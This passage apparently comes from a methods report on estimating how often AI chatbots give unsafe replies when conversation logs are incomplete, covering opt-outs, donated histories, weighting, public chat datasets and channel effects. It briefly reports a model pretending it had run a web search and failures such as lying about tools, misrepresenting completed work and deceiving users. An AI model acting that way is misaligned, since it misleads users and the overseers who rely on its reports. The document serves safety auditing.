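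Its method is still useful because the researchers had earlier chats from both groups and did not need to rely on self-reports. If a company's opt-out applies only to new conversations, an auditor may be able to make a similar comparison between the earlier chats of users who recently opted out and the chats of users who stayed. If the failure rates were already different, weighting by age and country would probably not be enough to correct for the missing users. Similar rates would be less informative, since some people may opt out when they start to discuss something private.

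Donated histories can also differ from other public data in ways that have little to do with demographics. The 300 paid donors in *Bowling with ChatGPT* averaged 6.0 exchanges per conversation, compared with 2.6 for similarly frequent users of WildChat. WildChat's users knew in advance that their conversations would be shared, while the donors gave permission afterwards. Knowing in advance may have made WildChat's users more guarded, but they also used a different service, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of consent.

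### What consent design changes

Many people who agree to donate their data never do so. Keusch, Pankowska and colleagues (2024), in *Do You Have Two Minutes to Talk about Your Data?*, asked over 900 German Facebook users for their account data. About 80% were willing, but only about a third of those completed the donation, according to a summary by Zhao, Magu and colleagues (2026), in *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data*. *How Much Data Should I Request?* (2026) found that requests for longer periods of Facebook and Instagram data increased dropout, largely because the platforms took longer to deliver the files. An auditor who needs only recent conversations should therefore not ask for a full history.

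The type of conversation may matter more than the wording of the request. In *Trust by Context, Not by Design?*, Wildemann and Ambach (2026) had Swiss residents ask a chatbot about upcoming votes, then asked them to donate the conversation to help train a public AI model. Of the 205 people analyzed, 188 (92%) agreed. The researchers randomly varied whether people saw a label about data handling and whether they got a panel for setting their own terms. Neither made a detectable difference, and between 90% and 93% of people agreed in each of the four groups.

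The 92% figure comes from a simulated donation, and people had typed only a few questions about public votes to a chatbot they had just started using. Donors on Character.AI had to install a browser extension and hand over real conversations, many of them romantic or emotional. The 92% figure is therefore weak evidence of how many people would donate a conversation about self-harm.

The panel did affect what researchers would have received. About a quarter of the people who used it chose to share only their own questions or only the topics, rather than the full conversation. Without the answers, an auditor cannot tell whether the chatbot failed. About two thirds allowed only academic research, which might rule out an audit by the company itself. *The Role of Privacy Guarantees in Voluntary Donation of Private Health Data* (2024) similarly found that people were less willing to donate health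 data to for-profit organisations, while showing them a privacy statement had no direct effect.

Zhao and colleagues argue that donors should be able to choose which platforms, kinds of data and periods they share. This gives people control over sensitive material and might persuade some who would otherwise refuse, but it also creates gaps that depend on content, which weighting cannot correct. In *Longitudinal Data Donation Behavior and Data Omission across Four Social Media Platforms*, Wedel and Ohme (2026) let donors delete individual items before submitting their data and measured how this affected completeness. For chatbot histories, the export software could record how many conversations a donor withheld and when they took place, without keeping any text, so that the auditor would at least know the size of the gap.

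Demographic weights can correct only part of the bias that arises when some users don't share their logs. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) collected complete histories from paid volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan and states that the volunteers were not demographically representative. Weighting them to match each country's ages and education levels would still leave a sample made up only of people willing to sell their chat history.

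### Grading a sample of part B

Survey researchers can also measure nonresponse directly by making an extra effort to reach a random sample of the people who did not answer. Even a small sample provides evidence about *q*, the failure rate among the missing conversations. Asking opted-out users for permission would lead to more refusals, but the company still has most of their conversations. It could run an automated grader on a random sample of part B and release only the number of failures.

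*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) used one model to summarise each conversation in a sentence and another to assign the summary to one of 15 topics, in order to report how common each topic was. This method is fairly simple technically, but getting permission is harder because these chats are normally closed to an audit.

In the invented example, the company gets permission and grades 20,000 conversations from part B, divided among its three groups in proportion to their size. The grader finds 12 failures.

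| Group | Conversations graded | Failures | Rate per 100,000 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users who opted out | 12,000 | 5 | 42 | 14 to 97 |
| Temporary chats | 5,000 | 4 | 80 | 22 to 205 |
| Deleted chats | 3,000 | 3 | 100 | 21 to 292 |
| All of part B | 20,000 | 12 | 60 | 31 to 105 |

A rate of 60 per 100,000 means about 12,000 failures a week in part B, more than the 10,000 in part A, which has two and a half times as many conversations. Part B's interval does not overlap with part A's, which is 14 to 27, so the difference is probably not due to chance. The order of the three groups fits the idea that choices about a single chat are more closely linked to content, but the groups' intervals overlap too much to confirm it. If the permission covered 200,000 conversations and the rate stayed the same, the interval for all of part B would narrow to about 50 to 72.

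An auditor can also use the count to test the weighting methods. Suppose weighting part A to match part B's countries, subscriptions and lengths of use predicts a rate of 25 per 100,000 for part B. Known traits would then explain only 5 of the 40 extra failures per 100,000 in part B. The rest would come from content or from traits that nobody recorded, and an auditor who had relied on weighting would have underestimated part B's failure rate by more than half.

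False alarms are a serious concern because nobody is allowed to read the 12 flagged conversations to confirm them. A grader with a specificity of 99.9% would wrongly flag about 20 conversations in 20,000, which is more than the 12 actually flagged. The company therefore needs a much stricter procedure, such as having a second model check every flag, and should first test it on part A, where people can read the results. If the procedure raised four false alarms in 200,000 conversations there, the auditor would expect 0.4 in the part B sample, which would lower the rate only from 60 to 58 per 100,000. However, people in part B may discuss self-harm more often, and those conversations are easier to flag by mistake. If false alarms were three times as common in part B, the rate would be 54.

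With only a count and no text, the auditor cannot tell how serious the 12 failures were or whether they had a common cause that the company could fix. The grader may also miss failures that a person would notice, such as replies to users who refer to self-harm in a private code. If it misses more of them in part B than in part A, the true difference between the two parts is larger than the measured one.

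The grader also cannot examine conversations that the company has already erased, and even a sample drawn promptly may miss some. Suppose the company had erased 1 million of part B's 20 million conversations before the draw. If the erased conversations failed at 60 per 100,000, like the rest, the estimate would still be correct. If they failed at 333 per 100,000, the rate in the earlier example where users deleted half of all failed conversations, part B's true rate would be about 74 per 100,000.

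## Countries and platforms with no usable log

The company has only counts for part D, the 10 million weekly conversations on other companies' clouds, so it can't run a grader on them as it could on most of the missing conversations in part B. Whole countries can also be missing from the log, for example because the company doesn't offer the assistant there. The auditor needs evidence from outside the log to say anything about these groups.

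### Why weights cannot fill an empty group

If users in Ghana had 500,000 conversations and the auditor sampled 2,000 of them, each sampled conversation has a weight of 250. If the log contains none of the 500,000, the auditor has no conversations to weight, and calculating the weight would mean dividing 500,000 by zero.

The auditor can still make the weights add up by increasing those of other groups. Doubling part A's weights from 250 to 500 brings their total to 100 million conversations and the estimate to 20,000 failures a week. But this assumes that parts B, C and D fail at part A's rate of 20 per 100,000 conversations, and readers can't tell that from the estimate alone.

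A group can also be missing from the sample by chance. If the log has 500 conversations from a small country and the auditor randomly selects one in 250, about 13% of samples will contain none of them. The method is still sound in that case, and a larger sample will probably include the country, but increasing the sample size can't help if the log has no conversations from that country.

The auditor then has three options. The first is to narrow the claim, for instance to "use of the assistant outside other companies' clouds", which covers 90 million of the 100 million conversations. This takes little effort and is accurate, but a hospital that uses the assistant through a cloud platform learns nothing from it. The second is to collect new data, such as donated conversations, which takes time and may attract unusual people. The third is to apply the rate from a similar group and state an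 assumption about how much the two groups could differ.

### Small countries, VPNs and languages

Researchers often withhold results for small groups so that nobody can identify the people in them. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) report each Copilot figure only as an average over more than 200 users. A similar rule in a safety audit would remove the smallest countries, but their samples would be too small to estimate failure rates precisely anyway. A country with 0.1% of part A's traffic would have about 200 conversations in the sample of 200,000. Finding no failures among them would only show that the failure rate is below about 1,500 per 100,000.

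Merging small countries into a region solves the privacy problem, but it also applies rates from one country to another. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) estimates the share of working-age people who use AI in 147 economies. Nigeria, Ghana, Benin and Mali all have the same figure, 8.71%, because the researchers had too little data for each and used a regional average. Their table marks such countries with a symbol. An audit should do the same so that readers don't mistake a regional average for a separate measurement of each country.

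People who use a VPN to route their traffic through another country are logged under that country. Suppose the log shows 1 million conversations from the Netherlands, but 200,000 of them come from people in a country where the assistant is unavailable. If the Dutch conversations fail at a rate of 15 per 100,000 and the others at 60, the calculated rate for the Netherlands is 24. The other country has no conversations in the log, so it seems to need no attention.

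The overall rate for part A is still correct, because each conversation counts once, whichever country it is logged under. The error affects comparisons between countries and any weights based on country. Hicke and Tomlinson dropped WildChat addresses that were linked to more than three countries, states or languages. That makes sense in a study of individual users, but in a safety audit it would remove many VPN users. It is better to keep their conversations under "country unknown" and use the language or billing country as a clue.

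An audit can also miss people because of their language, even when their conversations are in the log. Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) collected conversations in 95 languages for *SHARECHAT*, but one of their two toxicity detectors supported only some of those languages, which left 73% of the conversations to check for toxicity. In the health audit described below, 5% to 9% of each country's conversations were not assigned to a topic, and those were often multilingual.

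A grader may read every language but miss a larger share of failures in some of them. If it catches 90% of failures in English and 45% in Yoruba, and the true failure rates are equal, the measured rate for Yoruba will be half the rate for English. The auditor can check for this by having people translate known failures and counting how many the grader flags in each language.

The assistant's ability also varies by language, so it is risky to apply a rate from English to other languages. According to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), GPT-3.5 Turbo correctly answered about 70% of the questions on a general knowledge test in English and 50% in Japanese. For GPT-4o, the gap was 9 points. On a harder version of the test, GPT-5 did slightly better in Japanese than in English. The risk seems to be shrinking for Japanese, although a knowledge test doesn't measure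 unsafe advice. Languages with less written material may be further behind.

### Estimating how many people are missing

A missing country matters more if many people there use the assistant. The company can usually count its own users by country, but an outside auditor needs another source. Microsoft's *AI User Share* estimates the proportion of people aged 15 to 64 in each country who use AI tools:

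AI User Share = share of Microsoft users who use AI × share of people with a desktop device × mobile scaling factor.

The calculation has more steps than the formula suggests. Take an invented country with 20 million people of working age.

Misra and colleagues start with usage data that Windows computers send to Microsoft. They count visits to 19 AI tools, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and exclude people with less than 90 minutes of recorded use in the month. Suppose 40% of the remaining users in the invented country visited an AI tool.

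Users can refuse to send this data. In countries where the proportion who send it is below the global average, the researchers blend the local result with the global one:

adjusted share = (*α*/*ᾱ*) × local share + (1 − *α*/*ᾱ*) × global share,

where *α* is the proportion of users in the country who send data and *ᾱ* is the global average of that proportion. If the country's proportion is half the average and the global share of AI users is 30%, the adjusted share is 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 30%, or 35%.

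For desktop access, the researchers estimate the total number of computers and tablets by dividing the number of active Windows devices by Windows' market share, then divide that total by the working-age population. They rescale the result so that the country with the fewest devices per person gets 0.1 and a country at the 90th percentile gets 1. The score is therefore relative, despite its name in the formula. If the invented country scores 0.5, its desktop share of AI users is 17.5%.

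The last step adds phones. If the country has 1.2 times as much web traffic from phones as from desktops, the researchers assume the same ratio holds for AI and multiply the 17.5% desktop share by 1.2 to get a mobile share of 21%. Some people use both devices, so they subtract an overlap of 17.5% × 21%, or 3.7%. This assumes that people who use AI on one device are no more or less likely to use it on the other. The final share is 34.8%, or about 7 million people.

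Misra and colleagues acknowledge that the true overlap is probably larger, so their method may count some people twice. If everyone who used AI on a computer also used it on a phone, the share in the example would be 21%, or 4.2 million people. The assumption about phones matters most in countries where few people own computers, which are often where an auditor has the least other data.

Microsoft estimated that 17.8% of the world's working-age population used generative AI in the first quarter of 2026. The figure was 18.8% in the second quarter, according to a September 2026 report by the Thai news site RYT9. The worldwide figure is probably more reliable than those for some individual countries. The Straits Times' *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026) notes that the estimates only partly captured Apple devices and lacked consolidated data for Russia,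 Iran and China. Microsoft put China at 16.4%, but official Chinese statistics had earlier given a much higher figure, according to the Polish news site Forsal.pl's *AI dodatkowo pogłębia podział świata na bogatą północ i ubogie południe?* (2026).

An auditor also has to estimate the number of conversations from the number of users. The measure doesn't help with this because it counts someone who tried one AI tool once the same as someone who uses several every day. Suppose that between 5% and 20% of the invented country's 7 million AI users use the audited assistant, and that each has three to seven conversations a week with it. The country then has between about 1 million and 10 million conversations a week, which is too many to ignore, but the range is far too wide to use as a weight.

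### Paying for conversations in four countries

An outside auditor can estimate a country's failure rate, which can't be inferred from the country's size, by paying people there for their conversations. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, an October 2026 audit by Shreyasi Roy Chowdhury and Kiran Garimella, did this in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. The researchers recruited 1,252 people through Clickworker, a site that pays people for small online tasks. The participants exported their complete ChatGPT histories, which contained 202,590 conversations from December 2022 to February 2026.

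The researchers sorted the conversations by topic and found 15,555 about health. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro then scored ChatGPT's replies for safety from 1 to 7, taking into account how likely and severe any harm would be and whether the reply included safeguards. Each conversation received the score of its worst reply, and a score of 3 or less counted as high-risk.

| Country | Health conversations | High-risk conversations | Users with at least one |
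|---|---|---|---|
| India | 6,343 | 21.5% | 58.3% |
| Nigeria | 2,976 | 20.6% | 51.6% |
| Brazil | 4,657 | 22.3% | 58.5% |
| Pakistan | 1,579 | 26.3% | 61.7% |

The last column covers only the 754 donors who had discussed health with ChatGPT. They averaged about 21 health conversations each, which helps explain why most had at least one high-risk conversation. If each conversation had an independent one-in-five chance of being high-risk, about 99% of people with 21 conversations would have had one. The column's figures are much lower, probably because many donors had only a few health conversations or because the high-risk ones were concentrated among certain users.

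A high-risk score doesn't mean that anyone came to harm. To check the ratings, one of the researchers read 400 of the health conversations and found a specific problem in all 128 that Gemini had rated high-risk. In 56 of them, for example, ChatGPT failed to refer the user to a professional or understated how serious the situation was. This supports the ratings, although the researcher wasn't a clinician and didn't look for dangerous replies that Gemini had missed. The 400 were probably not a simple random sample, since 32% of them were high-risk, compared with about 22% of all the health conversations.

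The share of high-risk conversations depended much more on the type of question than on the country. Between 40% and 48% of conversations about managing a known condition were high-risk, as were 33% to 40% of those about symptoms, compared with 8% to 12% of requests for general health information. These differences were large and in the same direction in all four countries, so they are unlikely to result from who happened to sign up.

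The gap between Pakistan and the other countries is weaker evidence. It is at most 6 percentage points, and a few donors with long histories could account for much of it. The donors also used different versions of ChatGPT over three years. The high-risk rate rose with each main model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, so a country whose donors started later could look more dangerous for that reason alone.

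Weighting could correct some imbalances within the sample. In Nigeria, 27.7% of health conversations from women were high-risk, compared with 10.0% of those from men. The overall rate of 20.6% implies that about 60% of the conversations came from women. Giving women and men equal weight would lower the rate to about 19%, but the sample would still contain only people willing to sell their chat history.

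A paid sample like this can show that a failure occurs in real use, what forms it takes and which kinds of question trigger it, and it can justify a larger study. It can't show that 26.3% of Pakistani health conversations with ChatGPT are high-risk, and the researchers say their figures are not national rates.

Complete histories also show how what a user revealed earlier affects the risk of a later conversation, which the company's log can't show if it contains only separate conversations. For 5,657 of the health conversations, the researchers gave Gemini a summary of what the user had revealed earlier, such as a chronic illness. The share of high-risk conversations rose by 13 to 17 percentage points, depending on the country, and fitness advice went from one of the safest subjects to one of the riskiest. An exercise plan that suits most people can be dangerous for someone recovering from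 surgery. Even without the summaries, the conversations of these 427 users were riskier than average, so the higher rates don't apply to everyone.

### Old public chats as a substitute for a private log

An outside auditor can use public conversations without recruiting anyone. WildChat is one such collection, but researchers gathered it mainly in 2023 and 2024, and its replies come from models that few people still use. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI therefore kept the old conversations but replaced the last reply in each.

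Researchers chose 100,000 WildChat conversations at random, removed the final reply from each, and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new one. A grader then looked for the same failures that OpenAI tracks in ChatGPT. OpenAI could also measure how often those failures occurred with real users, so the researchers could check their predicted failure rates, which outsiders cannot do.

The researchers measured each error by dividing the larger of the predicted and real rates by the smaller. The average error was 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 when they applied the same method to recent private ChatGPT conversations. For a prediction of 20 failures per 100,000, an error of 2.44 would mean a real rate of about 8 or 49, and an error of 1.75 would mean about 11 or 35.

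Many individual predictions were less accurate than the average. Sheahan and Carroll, who ran the test on five OpenAI models, found that 95% of the WildChat predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate, so a prediction of 20 could mean a real rate of roughly 2 to 220. WildChat was also of limited help in comparing models. Predictions based on it correctly identified which of two models would have the lower rate of a given failure 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

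Prompts written for older models can still trigger new failures. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. It did this about as often when answering WildChat prompts as it did when answering real users, although the people who wrote the WildChat prompts had never used GPT-5.1.

The method works much less well for tasks in which a model uses tools or works in several steps. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large for six failures of this kind, such as lying about tools or misrepresenting what work was complete, as for the other failures. That multiple can't be on the same scale as the average error of 2.44. If six of the 19 failures had errors of at least 37, the average over all 19 would be above 12. They call the 37 a comparison of "raw" errors, and a few predictions close to zero may have inflated it. The method does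 poorly on these tasks because WildChat contains few of them. About 67% of the conversations in the test had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

The real rates in this test came from consumer ChatGPT, so the results are mainly useful to an outsider studying something like part A. They don't show that WildChat can predict failures among business customers on a cloud platform. They also don't show that it works for other companies' models, since WildChat's users were talking to OpenAI's models. Part of the error comes from rerunning the model outside the real product, and better prompts wouldn't fix that.

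Sheahan and Carroll tried the method on 15 models from four companies, using 10,000 WildChat prompts and an OpenAI model as the judge. Anthropic researchers had tested 11 of these models with artificial conversations, and their results put the models in almost the same order. This is some support for using WildChat to rank models overall, but nobody could check the rates without the other companies' logs.

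### Who wrote the public chats

The results of such a test depend on whose conversations are in the public collection. WildChat's users got free access to GPT models through Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data, in return for letting researchers publish their chats. LMSYS-Chat-1M's users could try 25 models on its websites, one of which, Chatbot Arena, was built for comparing models. For ShareChat, Yan and colleagues searched the Internet Archive for links that users of ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude had created to share conversations publicly.

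The table uses their figures. The toxicity rates are the shares that OpenAI's moderation software flagged, and the WildChat rates come from the paper that introduced that dataset.

| | WildChat | LMSYS-Chat-1M | ShareChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 3.2 million | 1 million | 142,808 |
| Average exchanges per conversation | 1.6 | 2.0 | 4.6 |
| User messages flagged as toxic | 6.05% | 3.08% | 2.9% |
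| Replies flagged as toxic | 5.18% | 4.12% | 3.2% |
| When users decided to share | Before the chat | Before the chat | Afterwards |
| Likely bias | Technical users; private subjects left out | People trying out models | Chats that users were happy to show others |

ShareChat's users weren't writing for an audience, which probably makes their messages more natural. But they later chose which conversations to publish, and few people would publish one in which they had abused the chatbot or asked about suicide. Yan and colleagues attribute the dataset's low toxicity to this selection. This is a serious drawback for a safety audit because, on every platform in ShareChat, users who wrote more toxic messages also tended to get more toxic replies. A collection with too few of these users will probably make the models look safer than they are.

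ShareChat is also a poor basis for comparing companies. ChatGPT accounts for 72% of the conversations, while Claude has 946. OpenAI's software flagged 6.3% of Grok's replies, the highest rate of any platform, and 3.1% of Claude's. Another detector, Detoxify, flagged Claude's replies most often, at 6.4%, compared with 3.7% of Grok's. An auditor who used only one of these detectors would rank either Grok or Claude as the worst, depending on which detector they chose.

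WildChat's size depends on the release. Yan and colleagues count 3.2 million conversations, while *Bowling with ChatGPT* counts 4.7 million. The difference is probably due to toxicity filtering, since the open release leaves out conversations that automated filters flagged, and researchers have to request the full one. Someone who used the open release to estimate how often a model produces harassment would miss many of the most relevant conversations. An audit should therefore name the release it used.

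Researchers also seem to disagree about whether heavy users dominate WildChat. Hicke and Tomlinson conclude that it greatly over-represents "power" users, but *Bowling with ChatGPT* reports that nearly 95% of WildChat users have only one conversation and about 99% have fewer than ten.

*Bowling with ChatGPT* lists 2.64 million users and 4.74 million conversations in WildChat. If 95% of the users have one conversation each, they account for about 53% of the conversations. If another 4% have between two and nine each, the busiest 1% account for between 27% and 43%. Heavy users therefore supply a large minority of WildChat's conversations. Their true share may be higher, because WildChat identifies users only by a scrambled network address, so someone who connects from several places looks like several occasional users.

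Hicke and Tomlinson's claim is mostly about what people use the chatbot for. Programming made up 14.5% of conversations among the least active WildChat users and 5.1% among the least active Copilot users. For creative writing, the figures were 21.6% and 3.5%. Even people who used WildChat once or twice had interests closer to those of Copilot's heaviest users. Both studies can be right. Limiting conversations per person would not make WildChat typical of ordinary chatbot use.

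Hicke and Tomlinson found large spikes in WildChat's traffic late in the collection period, caused not by conversation but by prompts that repeated one template for jobs such as translation, and they left out everything from September 2024 onwards. Software probably sent many of these prompts, so they look more like part C or D than part A. But they came from users of a free service, and there is no reason to think paying businesses send the same mixture.

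Weighting WildChat to match the topics in another log may not remove these differences. In *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, Suh and Chang (2026) trained a classifier to tell which of two collections a conversation came from, using only the user's messages. For WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, it was right 78.7% of the time, against 50% for guessing. When they chose subsets of the two collections with the same mix of topics, purposes, kinds of follow-up message and lengths, the classifier was still right 74.9% of the time.

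Matching by topic therefore leaves most of the detectable differences in place. Some may be harmless, such as habits of phrasing that don't affect whether a model fails, and Suh and Chang did not measure failure rates. An auditor can still weight by topic, because topic strongly affects safety, but shouldn't assume that the weighted collection represents a different group of users.

### Carrying a rate over to part D

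Before applying a rate to a group without data, an auditor can test the method on groups with known rates. Suppose the health audit had no results for Pakistan, and the auditor used the average of the other three countries. The prediction would be 21.5%, while the measured rate was 26.3%, or 1.2 times as high. Repeating this for the other countries gives errors between 2% and 13%.

These small errors are encouraging, but all four samples came from the same recruitment site and the same product, and high-risk conversations were common. The rates of rare failures can vary much more between groups. Carrying over separate rates for different kinds of conversation is also safer than carrying over a single average, which would miss differences in the mix of conversations. Suppose that in a new country 40% of conversations about symptoms and conditions are high-risk, as are 10% of other health conversations.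 The overall rate would be 19% if the first kind made up 30% of health conversations and 28% if it made up 60%.

Of the groups with a known failure rate, part C is the most like part D, because both consist mainly of requests from other businesses' software. The auditor measures part C's rate separately, at 10 per 100,000 conversations, and assumes that part D's is 0.5 to 3 times as high, or 5 to 30 per 100,000. Part D has 10 million conversations a week, so it would have 500 to 3,000 failures a week. These figures are invented, like the others for this assistant, and the multiples are a judgement rather than a confidence interval.

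The range extends further upwards because a few customers could raise the rate a lot. Part D may contain hardly any conversations about self-harm if it consists mostly of office work, but far more than part C if it includes a popular companion app.

The auditor can check whether the limits for part D are plausible by working out what share of its conversations would have to concern health or relationships to reach them. Suppose 5% of part C's conversations concern these topics and fail at 110 per 100,000, as they do in part A. The rest must then fail at about 4.7 per 100,000 for part C's overall rate to be 10. If both rates also hold in part D, the lower limit of 5 would require almost no such conversations, and the upper limit of 30 would require about 24%.

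The cloud companies may be able to say which industries their customers belong to. If half of part D's traffic came from health and companion apps, its rate would be about 57 per 100,000, and the auditor would have to raise the upper limit. Without that information, the auditor can use the WildChat test to see how large the error might be. An error of the test's average size, a factor of 2.44 either way, would put part D anywhere from about 4 to 24 per 100,000, which starts slightly below the assumed range. In the test, 95% of predictions were off by no more than a factor of 11, and an error that large would widen the range to about 1 to 110. The test compared different data, so its errors don't apply directly to part D, but they show how far a reasonable substitute can be from the truth.

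Part D is a tenth of the traffic, so changing its assumed rate from 5 to 30 per 100,000 changes the assistant's overall rate by only 2.5 per 100,000. In a report about cloud customers alone, the same range would leave the rate uncertain by a factor of six.

Some cloud customers may be willing to run the grader on their own logs and share only the counts. If they checked 200,000 conversations and found 24 failures, their rate would be 12 per 100,000, with a 95% interval of about 8 to 18. But companies that agree to an audit may be more careful about safety, so the auditor should apply this result only to the customers who took part and keep an assumed range for the rest.

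## Comparing conversations recorded in different ways

The guess about part D started from part C's failure rate, which is half of part A's. To measure part C's rate, the company asked its ordinary business customers for permission to grade their conversations, and found 10 failures in the 100,000 it graded. These figures are invented, as before.

The lower rate for business customers has several possible explanations, so it doesn't show that the assistant is twice as safe for them. Business customers may ask for different things and mention self-harm less often. The model may also behave differently in their products, because each customer writes its own system prompt, chooses a model version and connects its own tools. Or the grader may see less of what happened, for instance because the API log leaves out tool calls such as the failed search in the pharmacy example.

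The auditor needs to separate these causes because they call for different responses. A difference in tasks needs no fix, a difference in behaviour may need a change to the product, and a difference in recording means one of the two rates is wrong.

### Removing the effect of the task mix

The auditor sorts both sets of conversations into personal and work use, with a broader definition of personal use than in the weekend example.

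| Type of use | Share of part A | Failures per 100,000 in part A | Share of part C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 60% | 30 | 10% |
| Work | 40% | 5 | 90% |

Part A's overall rate is 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 5, or 20 failures per 100,000. If each type of conversation failed equally often in both channels, part C's rate would be 0.1 × 30 + 0.9 × 5, or 7.5, so the difference in task mix lowers the rate by 12.5. The rate found by grading was 10, which is 2.5 higher than the task mix predicts. This gap estimates the *channel effect*, the difference in measured failure rate between channels for the same kinds of users and tasks. Part C therefore seems to do slightly worse than part A on similar tasks, even though its overall failure rate is half as high.

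The remaining difference could easily be due to chance. Ten failures in 100,000 conversations give a 95% interval of about 5 to 18, which includes 7.5. If the true rate were 7.5 per 100,000, about 22% of samples this size would contain 10 or more failures. Even if the auditor knew part A's rates exactly, they would need about 600,000 conversations from part C to distinguish a rate of 10 from 7.5.

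The size of the channel effect also depends on whose task mix the auditor uses. If four of part C's failures were among its 10,000 personal conversations and six among its 90,000 work conversations, the rates would be 40 and 6.7 per 100,000, compared with 30 and 5 in part A. The average difference is 2.5 with part C's mix and 6.7 with part A's. The smaller figure applies to business customers' current use, and the larger one to what would happen if the app's users moved to the API. The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa proposed averaging the two mixes in 1955, which here gives 4.6. An auditor can use any of these three figures but has to state which mix it is based on.

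The choice of categories can reverse the result. In an earlier example, conversations about health and relationships made up 10% of part A and failed at 110 per 100,000, while all others failed at 10. If conversations about health and relationships make up 5% of part C, the predicted rate is 15 and the channel effect is −5, so the business channel now looks better than the app. Neither way of sorting is detailed enough, because some work conversations are about health and many personal ones are about recipes. Combining the two would give four groups, but 10 failures are too few to divide among them. The auditor should publish both results, because publishing only one would mean choosing whether the effect appears positive or negative.

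The sample also covers only the 14 million weekly conversations under ordinary contracts. The other 6 million in part C come from customers with zero data retention, so there is no text to grade. If 5 per 100,000 of those conversations failed, part C's overall rate would be 8.5 per 100,000, and if 20 per 100,000 failed, it would be 13.

### Products from the same company

*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) compared a million conversations on Claude.ai with a million records from Anthropic's API. It classified 77% of the API records and about half of the Claude.ai conversations as automation, meaning that someone gives the model a task and adds little except corrections.

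Task mix explains some of this gap. Computing and mathematical tasks made up 44% of API use and 36% of Claude.ai use, while education tasks made up 3.6% and 12.3%, respectively. But use also differed between the two channels within the same kinds of task. Automation was the more common pattern for 97% of tasks on the API and for 47% on Claude.ai.

When Appel and colleagues compared countries, they removed the effect of task mix as in the part C calculation. They multiplied each task's share of a country's use by the worldwide automation rate for that task, added up the results to predict the country's automation rate, and compared the actual rate with this prediction.

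Anthropic later measured the two components for a different pair of products. It rated how much Claude decided for itself, on a scale from 1 to 5, in its coding agent Claude Code and in its chat and office products. The average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code. About two thirds of the gap arose because people delegated more of the same tasks in Claude Code, and one third because the kinds of output differed. For scripts and code snippets alone, the gap was 0.53 points.

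The larger component still mixes several causes. The more capable Claude Opus served 54% of the coding sessions but only 10% of the chat and office conversations. Among sessions that used the smaller Sonnet models, the gap was 0.26 points, so the choice of model probably explains some of the difference but not most of it. People also choose their product. Someone who wants to hand over a whole job may open Claude Code for that reason, and might have delegated just as much in the chat window if it were the only option.

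These ratings measure autonomy rather than failures, and users can want greater autonomy. But the ratings show that sorting conversations by task may leave most of a difference between products unexplained. An auditor who knows only a coding agent's mix of tasks shouldn't expect to predict its failure rate from chat logs.

### What the grader cannot see

Each API record in the study by Appel and colleagues is one prompt and one response, sometimes from the middle of a longer session, while each Claude.ai record is a conversation. A single exchange can look as if the user handed over a task and left, even if they spent an hour revising the result. Part of the gap between 77% for the API and one half for Claude.ai may therefore come from how the data were recorded. Most of the gap probably reflects a real difference in use, because businesses often build the API into software that runs without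 a person taking part.

A difference in units distorts failure rates more directly. Part A has 20 failures per 100,000 conversations but only 5 per 100,000 replies. If the 100,000 items from part C had been single replies, the fair comparison would have been with part A's rate per reply, and part C's failure rate would have been twice part A's instead of half. The auditor in the example joined the API requests into conversations before grading them.

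Gaps in a record often hide failures. If privacy software has replaced the name and dose of a medicine with a blank, the grader can't recognise a dangerous dose. If the record omits a photograph of a prescription that the user attached, the grader can't tell that the model misread the label. If earlier messages are missing, a question about which painkillers a shop sells looks harmless, even if 20 messages earlier the user wrote about wanting to die.

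When a log is missing the system prompt, a grader can flag acceptable replies or accept unsuitable ones. A charity that trains helpline volunteers might instruct the model to play a caller in despair, and without that instruction the model's lines could look like a serious failure. Another customer's system prompt might say that all its users are 13 years old, and a grader without that prompt may accept a reply suitable only for adults.

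Some logs also lack the model's private reasoning. Williams and colleagues used replies to old public chats to predict how often models would deceive users or otherwise act against the users' intentions. The predictions were off by an average factor of 2.5 when the grader could read the reasoning and 3.1 when it could not. Even if the reasoning made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in nine.

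The reasoning matters most for detecting failures that may not show in the reply, such as the concealed uncertainty discussed earlier. Unsafe advice about self-harm usually shows in the reply, so auditors would probably lose little without the reasoning.

Changing the grader can also create a false difference between channels. Appel and colleagues classified the same Claude.ai conversations with two versions of Claude. The newer version labelled 49% of them as automation, and the older one labelled 45%. An auditor should therefore use one version and one set of instructions for every channel. Anthropic (2026) did this in a report on how people use AI, where Claude answered the same questions about transcripts from Claude.ai and the API. However, a grader may still make more mistakes on one format than on the other, and an auditor can't detect this by using the same grader for both.

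### Recording the same conversations twice

Survey researchers have a similar problem, which they call a *mode effect*. People give different answers to the same question depending on whether they answer online, on paper or to an interviewer. In 2014 the Pew Research Center randomly assigned about 3,000 people to answer 60 questions either online or by telephone. The results differed by an average of 5.5 percentage points. On the phone, 62% said they were very satisfied with their family life, compared with 44% online, probably because people like to seem happier when they talk to a stranger.

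This result depended on random assignment. If people had chosen how to answer, older people might have preferred the phone, and the researchers could not have separated the effect of age from the effect of the phone. Users of AI products choose their channel, so a simple comparison of two logs cannot separate the effect of the channel from differences between the people who use it.

When a statistical office changes its method, it may run the old and new versions side by side for a while. The US government did this in 1992 and 1993, before introducing a new unemployment questionnaire. Early results suggested that the new version would raise the measured unemployment rate by about half a percentage point, but later analysis found almost no effect. Different households answered each version, so a difference between the households could look like an effect of the questions.

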